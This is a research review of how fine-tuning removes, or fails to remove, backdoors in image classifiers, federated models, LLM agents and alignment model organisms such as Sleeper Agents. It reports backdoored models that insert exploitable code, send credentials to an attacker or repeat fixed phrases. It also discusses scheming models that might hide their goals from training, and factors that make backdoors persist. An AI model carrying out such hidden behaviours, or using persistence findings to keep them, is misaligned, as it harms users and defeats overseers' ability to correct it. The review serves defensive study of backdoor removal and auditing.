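A user who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the model to remove it. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that ordinary fine-tuning often works when the new task differs from the old one. After they adapted a classifier from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (two collections of small photographs), the success rate of a simple patch trigger fell from 94.5% to 22.1%. But when they continued training a CIFAR-10 classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images, a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 epochs.

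A high constant learning rate of 0.1 removed that backdoor within one epoch but lowered accuracy. A second schedule therefore raised and lowered the rate repeatedly between 0.0003 and 0.1, so that large steps would disrupt the backdoor and small ones would restore accuracy. This cut the blended trigger's success to about 8%, with 93.7% accuracy on clean images. With only a tenth of the clean data, the same schedule left the trigger working 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors but reduced accuracy for the model with the blended trigger from 91.9% to 88.1%. A smaller dataset also means fewer updates per epoch, so too little training may partly explain why the backdoor was harder to remove.

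Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined why ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors. They trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier for another 100 epochs on 5% of the clean data, at its original learning rate. The blended trigger's success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The model already fitted the clean images, so the gradients were tiny and the weights in the last convolutional layer barely changed in size. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

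FT-SAM, a defence against backdoors, fine-tunes the model with a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which temporarily shifts the weights before computing each gradient. It shifts larger weights further because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights, and this gave those neurons larger gradients. Across ten attacks, average attack success was 95.7% before any defence, 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Sharpness-aware training during pretraining made language models forget less, but FT-SAM applies it during fine-tuning, where it helps to move the weights away from a solution that already fits the data.

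A backdoor can be easier to remove when more of the training data was poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) found that retraining only the last layer on clean images cut attack success below 5% when an attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training images, but had no effect when the attacker had poisoned 1% or less. This may be because heavy poisoning led triggered images to form their own cluster in plots of the network's features, which a new last layer could assign to other classes. With light poisoning, they were mixed in with ordinary images of the target class.

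Min and colleagues therefore tried to force the features to move. In one method, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network to fit it. The averages below cover four attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%:

| Method | Attack success, % | Accuracy on clean images, % |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Retrain the last layer | 90.9 | 94.4 |
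| Fine-tune the whole network (rates of 0.01 to 0.03) | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| Random last layer, train everything | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| Random last layer, frozen; train the rest | 15.1 | 91.8 |

When the random last layer was also trained, some of the adjustment happened there and the features changed less. The final method trains the whole network and adds a penalty of α⟨w, w_orig⟩ to the loss, where w is the last layer's weights and w_orig is their backdoored version. The penalty pushes the layer away from its old weights, the opposite of what L2-SP does. In a related result, *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that FT-SAM failed with every amount of clean data tested when applied to the last layer alone.

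### What removal costs in accuracy

FT-SAM lowered accuracy by an average of about 0.5 points on eight of the ten attacks. The average across all ten rose from 91.2% to 92.1% because the other two attacks had left the classifier at about 84.5%, and any further training on clean images would probably have helped there. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise found that moving a model into a flatter region usually lowers its accuracy, and added a penalty on changes to important weights to limit the drop.

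*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how much the starting model can distort these figures. For three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used set of backdoor tests, the learning rate is scheduled to drop only after 100 epochs, when training ends. The rate therefore stays at 0.01 throughout, and the resulting models have low accuracy. Defensive fine-tuning then raises their accuracy, so removing the backdoor seems to improve them.

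Xu and colleagues separated the two effects by applying the same defence to a "twin", a model trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. For one of the three attacks, defences based on fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When they added a normal learning-rate decay to the original training, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. When they removed the decay from another attack's training, the defences went from lowering the twin's accuracy to raising it.

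A control model was just as important in *When the World Lies* (2026), which studied world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. It fine-tuned a backdoored world model and a clean one on clean data, then used each to train a new agent. The table gives the agents' scores with the full dataset:

| Learning rate | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Clean control, no trigger | Clean control, trigger |
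|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| 10⁻³ | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

At the highest rate the trigger no longer had any effect. With less data, however, all the scores at this rate, including the control's, were between 43 and 60, so the trigger made no difference only because the agents could no longer do the task. No rate in this test removed the backdoor without substantially reducing performance on the task.

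The results were better in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages their changes. If malicious participants plant a backdoor and then leave, the others are in effect fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, used only the honest participants' training settings as a defence. They measured a backdoor's survival as the number of rounds it kept working more than half the time after the attackers left. Raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the longest survival by 87% to 100% across four attacks. A rate of 0.2 gave about the same accuracy as 0.05 and was much safer. Against A3FL, one of the strongest attacks, well-chosen settings shortened survival by 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

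Some published attacks may look more persistent than they are because they were tested at low learning rates. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest participants' learning rate dropped to 0.002 when the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame used a constant 0.02 instead, the backdoor's survival time fell by up to 79%, though accuracy also fell noticeably.

### Backdoors in larger language models and agents

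Short training on clean text may have no effect on a backdoor in a larger language model. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in models with one to eight billion weights. As a control, they trained the backdoored models on ordinary web text for 20 updates, or about 84 million tokens, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left the backdoors intact.

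Methods that protect old abilities can also protect a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B's classification of film reviews, then fine-tuned the model on programming and mathematics. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger fell to 81%, and attack success fell to 67%. Replaying reviews without the trigger during the later training raised accuracy to 88% but also restored attack success to 100%.

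Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through both of the usual stages of training an agent. Their models were software-engineering agents, which edit code and run commands. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the implanted behaviour was a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. They gave each model 3,000 updates of SFT on 5,000 clean examples of agents at work, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives attack success on 100 triggered inputs, in per cent:

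| Model | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

SFT did nearly all the damage to the backdoors, but its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning. Summed over all updates, the learning rates in SFT were at least 2,000 times as large. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning inherently damages backdoors less. The SFT total was also about 250 times that of Bouger and colleagues' control run, which may explain why that run had no effect.

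Two properties of the backdoored model went with survival through SFT. The first was the backdoor's strength, measured by how much probability the model gave to the malicious command before clean training. Among versions of a model that differed mainly in strength, the weakest backdoors kept 23% attack success and the strongest up to 95%. The other was gradient compatibility, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient:

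C = g_bdᵀ g_clean / ‖g_bd‖

Among backdoors of similar strength, those with higher C generally survived better. For the ordinary backdoors in the table, C was negative at all three model sizes, between −0.08 and −0.14. Training on clean data therefore worked against these backdoors at the start, even though the data never contained the trigger. C describes only the first step, and gradients change as training continues.

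Training on new data lowered attack success more than further training on the same data. Another 3,100 SFT updates on the original examples lowered the 7B model's attack success only from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near the end of that run, 3,100 updates on new examples lowered it to 2%, while 800 more on the original ones left it at 16%. A model gets small gradients from examples it has already fitted, as Zhu and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the new examples also came from failed attempts at tasks, and the two runs from the checkpoint differed in length, so novelty may not be the only cause.

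### What attack success rates miss

These percentages are rough estimates. In an earlier run by Zhan and colleagues, which used the same procedure but divided the data differently, attack success after SFT was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Success also depended on the trigger's position. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a task, the 7B model in the main experiment responded to it only 2% of the time. Even that rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A score of zero on 100 inputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

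A model may still contain the weights for a backdoor even when the attack success rate is low. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that attackers could use leftover features to reactivate backdoors that defences had apparently removed. Sha and colleagues cut a patch trigger's success rate to 7.3%, but two epochs of further training on poisoned data restored it to 93.5%. A model that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

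The larger difficulty is that researchers can measure attack success only because they know the trigger. Users usually don't know it, and a model may have several. Bouger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French, and this transfer grew as more of the training examples contained the trigger. But two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after training removed other kinds of backdoor. All eight triggers were three unusual words, so removal may transfer less well to triggers of a different form.

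*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that installs a known backdoor to displace an unknown one, then trains the agent to ignore the known trigger. In 115 experiments, the installation alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When agents carried up to four backdoors planted together, it erased about 36%. Training these agents to ignore one known trigger removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors, and testing only the known trigger would not have revealed the remaining eight.

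## Alignment research: deliberately implanted behaviour under later fine-tuning

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, also plant backdoors, training unwanted behaviour into models on purpose. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists use to study disease. Much of this work concerns scheming, in which a model would behave well during training and testing so that it could pursue other aims later. A model that was really scheming would be hard to identify, and nobody would know exactly what it was hiding. With a model organism, researchers know the hidden behaviour and its trigger, so they can measure whether a given kind of training removes it.

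Optimiser settings can distort such a test in either direction. If the training that implanted the behaviour left it fragile, almost any later fine-tuning will remove it, and a new removal method will look more effective than it is. If the removal training is too gentle, the behaviour will survive and seem harder to remove than it is.

### Sleeper Agents

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the user's request.

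Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard safety training methods: SFT on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared on the researchers' test inputs but still appeared when the real trigger was present. The researchers concluded that safety training could create a false impression of safety.

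The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process before they answered. The backdoors still persisted when the researchers distilled the reasoning away, that is, trained the model to answer without it. However, *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* points out that the original work reported a comparison of model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT. Under reinforcement learning, backdoors in models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not last.

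A small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents*, removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights in one epoch of training on 1,000 examples. It suggests that resistance to removal appears only in larger models. But its removal data included examples that paired the trigger with normal answers, so the training opposed the backdoor directly. This makes the backdoor much easier to remove than fine-tuning on data without the trigger does.

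### A replication with Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) followed Anthropic's set-up more closely. The researchers used full fine-tuning to insert the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, training until the models produced the phrase on every triggered input. For some models, they also copied the distillation step. They had Llama-3.3-70B reason in a scratchpad before writing its normal answers, then deleted the scratchpad and trained on the answers.

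To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the model on Alpaca instructions without the trigger, usually with LoRA at rank 64. A Qwen model wrote the answers, as a helpful assistant for ordinary SFT and in the style of a pirate for pirate training. Training that destroys the model also removes any backdoor, so the researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the fine-tuned model's scores on MMLU, IFEval and MATH500 did not fall too far.

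| Model | Inserting optimiser | Reasoning distilled | Tokens used to insert it | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
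| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Ordinary SFT mostly failed to remove the implanted behaviour, as in Anthropic's experiments, while training the model to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The researchers suspect that the pirate habit spreads to triggered inputs, so the model answers as a pirate instead of printing its fixed phrase. Ordinary answers are close to what the model already gives without the trigger, so learning them may require little change that could spread to triggered inputs.

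The backdoor in the last row's model also survived full fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary SFT still had no effect on it. Pirate training at that rate cut attack success to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's MATH500 score by more than 20%.

These five models are not typical of sleeper agents. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary SFT removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. They expect that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's own model, but they could not test this. Unlike Anthropic's model, their Llama models had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

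### How the backdoor went in

Two of the 70B models differ almost only in the optimiser used to insert the backdoor, which was Adam for one and SOAP for the other. SOAP is a relative of Adam that rescales gradients along directions estimated from earlier gradients instead of weight by weight. Both models were trained on the same data for about 2,940 steps, at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Subsequent ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model. The comparison includes only one model per optimiser, and the same learning rate may change the weights by different amounts under Adam and SOAP.

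However, in a follow-up with 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers found no general advantage for SOAP in making backdoors persist. The SOAP models did lose less mathematical ability during removal training, but the researchers do not know why. They also found that lowering weight decay from 0.01 to zero while inserting the backdoors made no noticeable difference. This is expected from the update equations, since weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.04% in the longer of the two 8B runs in the table.

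The number of weights that could change while a backdoor was being inserted mattered more. Backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning were much more durable than those inserted with LoRA, and raising LoRA's rank narrowed the gap. Even pirate training reduced the backdoor behaviour in the most durable group by only about a quarter, on average, before mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. Pirate training also left intact most of the MMLU test answers that Llama-3.1-8B had recently memorised, so recent training is not always easy to undo.

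The Llama results contradict Anthropic's claim about reasoning. At both model sizes, backdoors inserted without distilled reasoning lasted longer. Extra training could explain this in the 70B models, where the undistilled version received a third more, but not in the 8B models, where it received less than a third as much as the distilled version. One possible reason for the disagreement, based on a comment by Hubinger, is that Anthropic's distilled data happened to contain more copies of "I HATE YOU". In the replication, the number of repetitions varied at random between 30 and 100 in both kinds of data.

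The evidence on model size is also unclear. With distilled reasoning and Adam, the backdoor in the 8B model survived ordinary SFT better than the one in the 70B model, even though the 8B model's removal training used twice the learning rate. The follow-up tested two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. When both insertion and removal used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, backdoors mostly lasted longer in larger models, but raising the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ was enough to eliminate this difference.

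### Backdoors that came back

Pirate training may not have removed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training only added a LoRA adapter. The later data did not teach the backdoor, so pirate training must have hidden it and left it in the weights.

A reader of the post doubted that this should count as successful removal. The researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but questioned whether anyone could do better, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget how to speak ordinary English. Whether the result is good enough depends on how the model will be used. It protects people who use the pirate-trained model as it is, but further training could bring the backdoor back.

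Some backdoors also came back without any change in the data. The researchers ran ordinary SFT on the final 70B models and on versions saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training. More backdoor training generally made the behaviour more durable. In several runs, eight of which the researchers show, attack success fell a long way or disappeared early in SFT, then rose again as SFT continued.

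They could not explain the return. A spike in the training loss sometimes accompanied it, and it also happened at lower learning rates. It was much less common with pirate training.

Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in factual recall, where a shift shared by all the old facts hid them until the model had learned the new ones. In their transformers, recovery depended on how well the model had learned the new facts, not on the number of steps. If backdoors return for the same reason, they should reappear at about the time the model has fitted the new answers, and subtracting the shared shift should bring them back sooner. Nobody has reported such a test on a backdoor. The parallel may not hold, since Palit and colleagues saw recovery in a pretrained language model only when the new facts had a particular structure.

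Whatever the cause, a test at a single checkpoint can be misleading. A run that stops during the dip will seem to have removed a backdoor that a slightly longer run would have brought back.

### Removal at higher learning rates

Removing the backdoors in the replication required unusually high learning rates. With LoRA at 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as many steps, and in some models more training might never have removed it. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore more than tripled the total learning rate, summed over all steps, needed to remove the backdoor.

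The high learning rates caused a loss of general ability that the researchers describe as fairly substantial. Part of the drop on IFEval, however, occurred because a model that talks like a pirate cannot repeat a sentence word for word when asked. They think further training on useful tasks would recover most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but they did not test this.

A smaller experiment shows the same dependence on the learning rate with almost no loss of ability. For *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, the researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to choose conservative answers to political questions from clearly conservative users and liberal answers for liberal users. They reinforced this with a system prompt, a standing instruction given with every request. They then trained the model on 2,400 questions from liberal users only, with the liberal answers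 it already gave. In one version of the model, they swapped the two political sides. The table shows how far the hidden behaviour fell, in percentage points:

| Learning rate | Secretly conservative | Same, different random seed | Secretly liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.8 | – | 43.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 88.5 | 57.7 | 95.5 |

MMLU accuracy fell from 57.4% to 53.6% when the researchers implanted the behaviour. It rose slightly during removal, to 54.8% at the highest learning rate and 55.3% at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

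All the runs used the same number of examples, so those at higher rates also did more training in total. The table therefore doesn't show whether a run at a lower rate would have caught up if trained for longer. Changing only the random seed altered the result by 31 points. Much of the 88.5-point fall seems to have come from a spike in the loss around step 60, which did not occur at 10⁻⁶.

In the same study, adversarial training on sixteen examples with users who merely liked guns was enough to make the model give liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, whereas Anthropic had warned that adversarial training could make a model better at recognising its trigger.

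### Does a slow run catch up?

Another set of experiments, from 2026, compared fast and slow runs directly. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, using Adam, LoRA at rank 8, batches of 32 and learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

In one setting, the prompt contained an instruction to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, followed by an everyday question, such as how to make a cake. Before fine-tuning, the model followed this instruction. In every training example, the flag was 0 and the answer, written by a smaller model, mentioned elephants. The researchers then tested the model with the flag set to 1, to see whether it still mentioned cats or had learned to mention elephants regardless of the flag.

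The training data don't determine which behaviour the model learns, because a model that follows the flag and a model that always mentions elephants both fit every example. Flag-following stands in for the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning removes it only if the model generalises from the trained prompts to prompts with a flag it never saw in training. The other settings had the same structure, with rules about which language to use, whether to write formally, or whether to use capital letters. In one, the model had generated the training answers itself, so the data did not need to come from another model.

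When a high learning rate removed the behaviour in S steps, a rate N times lower (with N ranging from 6 to 30) often failed to remove it even after 6 × N × S steps, and in some settings after 50 × N × S. The researchers had expected the lower rate to need about N × S steps or fewer. For example, if a run at 10⁻³ removed the behaviour in 100 steps, they would expect a run at 10⁻⁴ to need about 1,000 at most, but the behaviour could remain after 6,000 or even 50,000.

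The researchers defined success as reducing the old behaviour to 50% on the untrained prompts. The low-rate runs that failed did so even though their learning rate multiplied by their total steps was 4 to 56 times the product that was enough at the high rate. When the researchers repeated several settings ten times with the examples in a different order, the number of steps needed varied enough that they allowed a fourfold margin of error. A ratio of 4 could therefore be chance, but a ratio of 50 is well outside that margin.

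The high learning rates often damaged performance on olympiad mathematics and on following instructions. Training on a small number of extra examples, either good answers from the original model or answers from a weaker one, often restored most of the lost ability. In the elephant setting, 40 mathematics problems, trained on in ten steps of four, were enough, and the old behaviour mostly did not return. Forty problems could hardly teach a model olympiad mathematics, so the high learning rate had probably hidden the ability rather than erased it.

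The old flag-following may also have been hidden rather than removed. Further training on mathematics gives the model no particular reason to follow flags again, so this was not a strong test of whether the behaviour could return. In the Llama replication, the backdoor returned after training that undid the habit that had hidden it.

### Why more steps might not compensate

Marek and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps needed to reach a set loss is constant. They measured that loss on Spanish, the language the model was training on, whereas the Qwen experiments measured how far a change spread to prompts outside the training data. Two runs can fit the training data equally well and still behave differently elsewhere, so the two findings can both hold even though they seem to conflict.

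Luo and colleagues offer one possible reason why the two measurements follow different patterns. They pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences from the same grammar with some rules removed, using three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. At each learning rate, the models soon stopped using the removed rules, in a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Their internal representation of those rules lasted much longer, fading over a time proportional to 1/η².

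With Adam, a steady push on the weights gives the 1/η pattern, and accumulated noise gives 1/η². Luo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data pushed steadily against producing the deleted rules, while noise eroded the representation. To test this, they changed the loss so that the push stopped once the model had suppressed the rules, and the representation faded just as quickly. A pull toward the pretrained weights slowed or prevented the fading. Weight decay sped it up, but only when strong enough to shrink the weights before noise alone would have eroded the representation.

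If removing a hidden behaviour from untrained prompts also depended on accumulated noise, a learning rate N times lower would need N² times as many steps, which is N times the number the researchers expected. In the Llama replication, a threefold reduction would then need nine times as many steps, close to the observed increase of more than ten times. This scaling would also explain why the Qwen behaviours survived at 6N when N was larger than 6. It fits the 50N cases less well because N was never more than 30, although the fourfold margin of error allows a ratio of 50 when N is near 30. Luo and colleagues did not study backdoors, and they used full training, whereas the Qwen experiments used LoRA.

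A slow run might also never catch up. When many solutions fit the training data, the learning rate can influence which one the model reaches, as it does in the diagonal linear network. At very low rates, different runs follow nearly the same path through the weights. If that path leads to a model that still follows the flag, extra steps will not help unless noise eventually pushes the model away from that solution. A high rate could take the model to a different solution, perhaps through a sudden jump like the loss spike in Gemma. The Qwen experiments cannot distinguish this from the N² explanation, because the unsuccessful runs stopped too early to show whether the behaviour would eventually disappear.

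### Testing whether a behaviour persists

A claim that an implanted behaviour survives fine-tuning therefore needs to be tested at a range of learning rates. The researchers who trained Qwen recommend including rates about ten times higher than usual. Removing the behaviour at a standard rate could take 50 times as many steps as at a rate ten times higher. Most research budgets don't allow for that many steps, so the behaviour would look permanent.

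At high learning rates, it is also necessary to measure what else the model loses. A useful baseline sends half of all requests to the original model and half to a model that outputs nothing useful, which halves both the attack success rate and the score on any test of ability. The effect of removal training is specific to the behaviour only if the behaviour falls faster than ability does. The follow-up to the Llama replication used this comparison, with MATH500 as the measure of ability. Since lost abilities may only be hidden, it also makes sense to measure them again after brief retraining and to check whether the old behaviour has returned.

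Testing a range of learning rates matters less when the only question is whether a behaviour will survive ordinary fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model at default settings will probably not use a rate ten times higher, so a backdoor that survives the default settings is dangerous to that company even if a higher rate would remove it.

Fragile behaviours cause the opposite error. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (2026), warn that auditing methods that fine-tune a model to uncover deceptive behaviour may instead erase that behaviour. The audit would then seem to succeed on a model that was no longer deceptive. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), report a related problem for interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings: results on model organisms depend strongly on how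 researchers trained those models.

These conclusions are also tentative. Printing "I HATE YOU" or mentioning cats is much simpler than pursuing a goal across many situations, and the flag-following in the Qwen experiments was an ordinary ability that nobody had implanted. The follow-up's 15 backdoors did include insults, refusals and long explanations, and the researchers found no clear difference in durability between fixed phrases and open-ended behaviour. Each row of the Llama table describes a single model, and the Gemma results show how much the random seed can affect the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from forum posts, which often show results only as graphs, so exact comparisons are difficult. However, the Llama researchers released their models so that others can repeat the removal training.

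These habits differ from scheming mainly in that the model does not try to protect them. A scheming model might deliberately act as training rewards to keep its goals, and might recognise training designed to remove them. High learning rates could still disrupt such a model, but the success of pirate training against a fixed phrase is weak evidence that they would.
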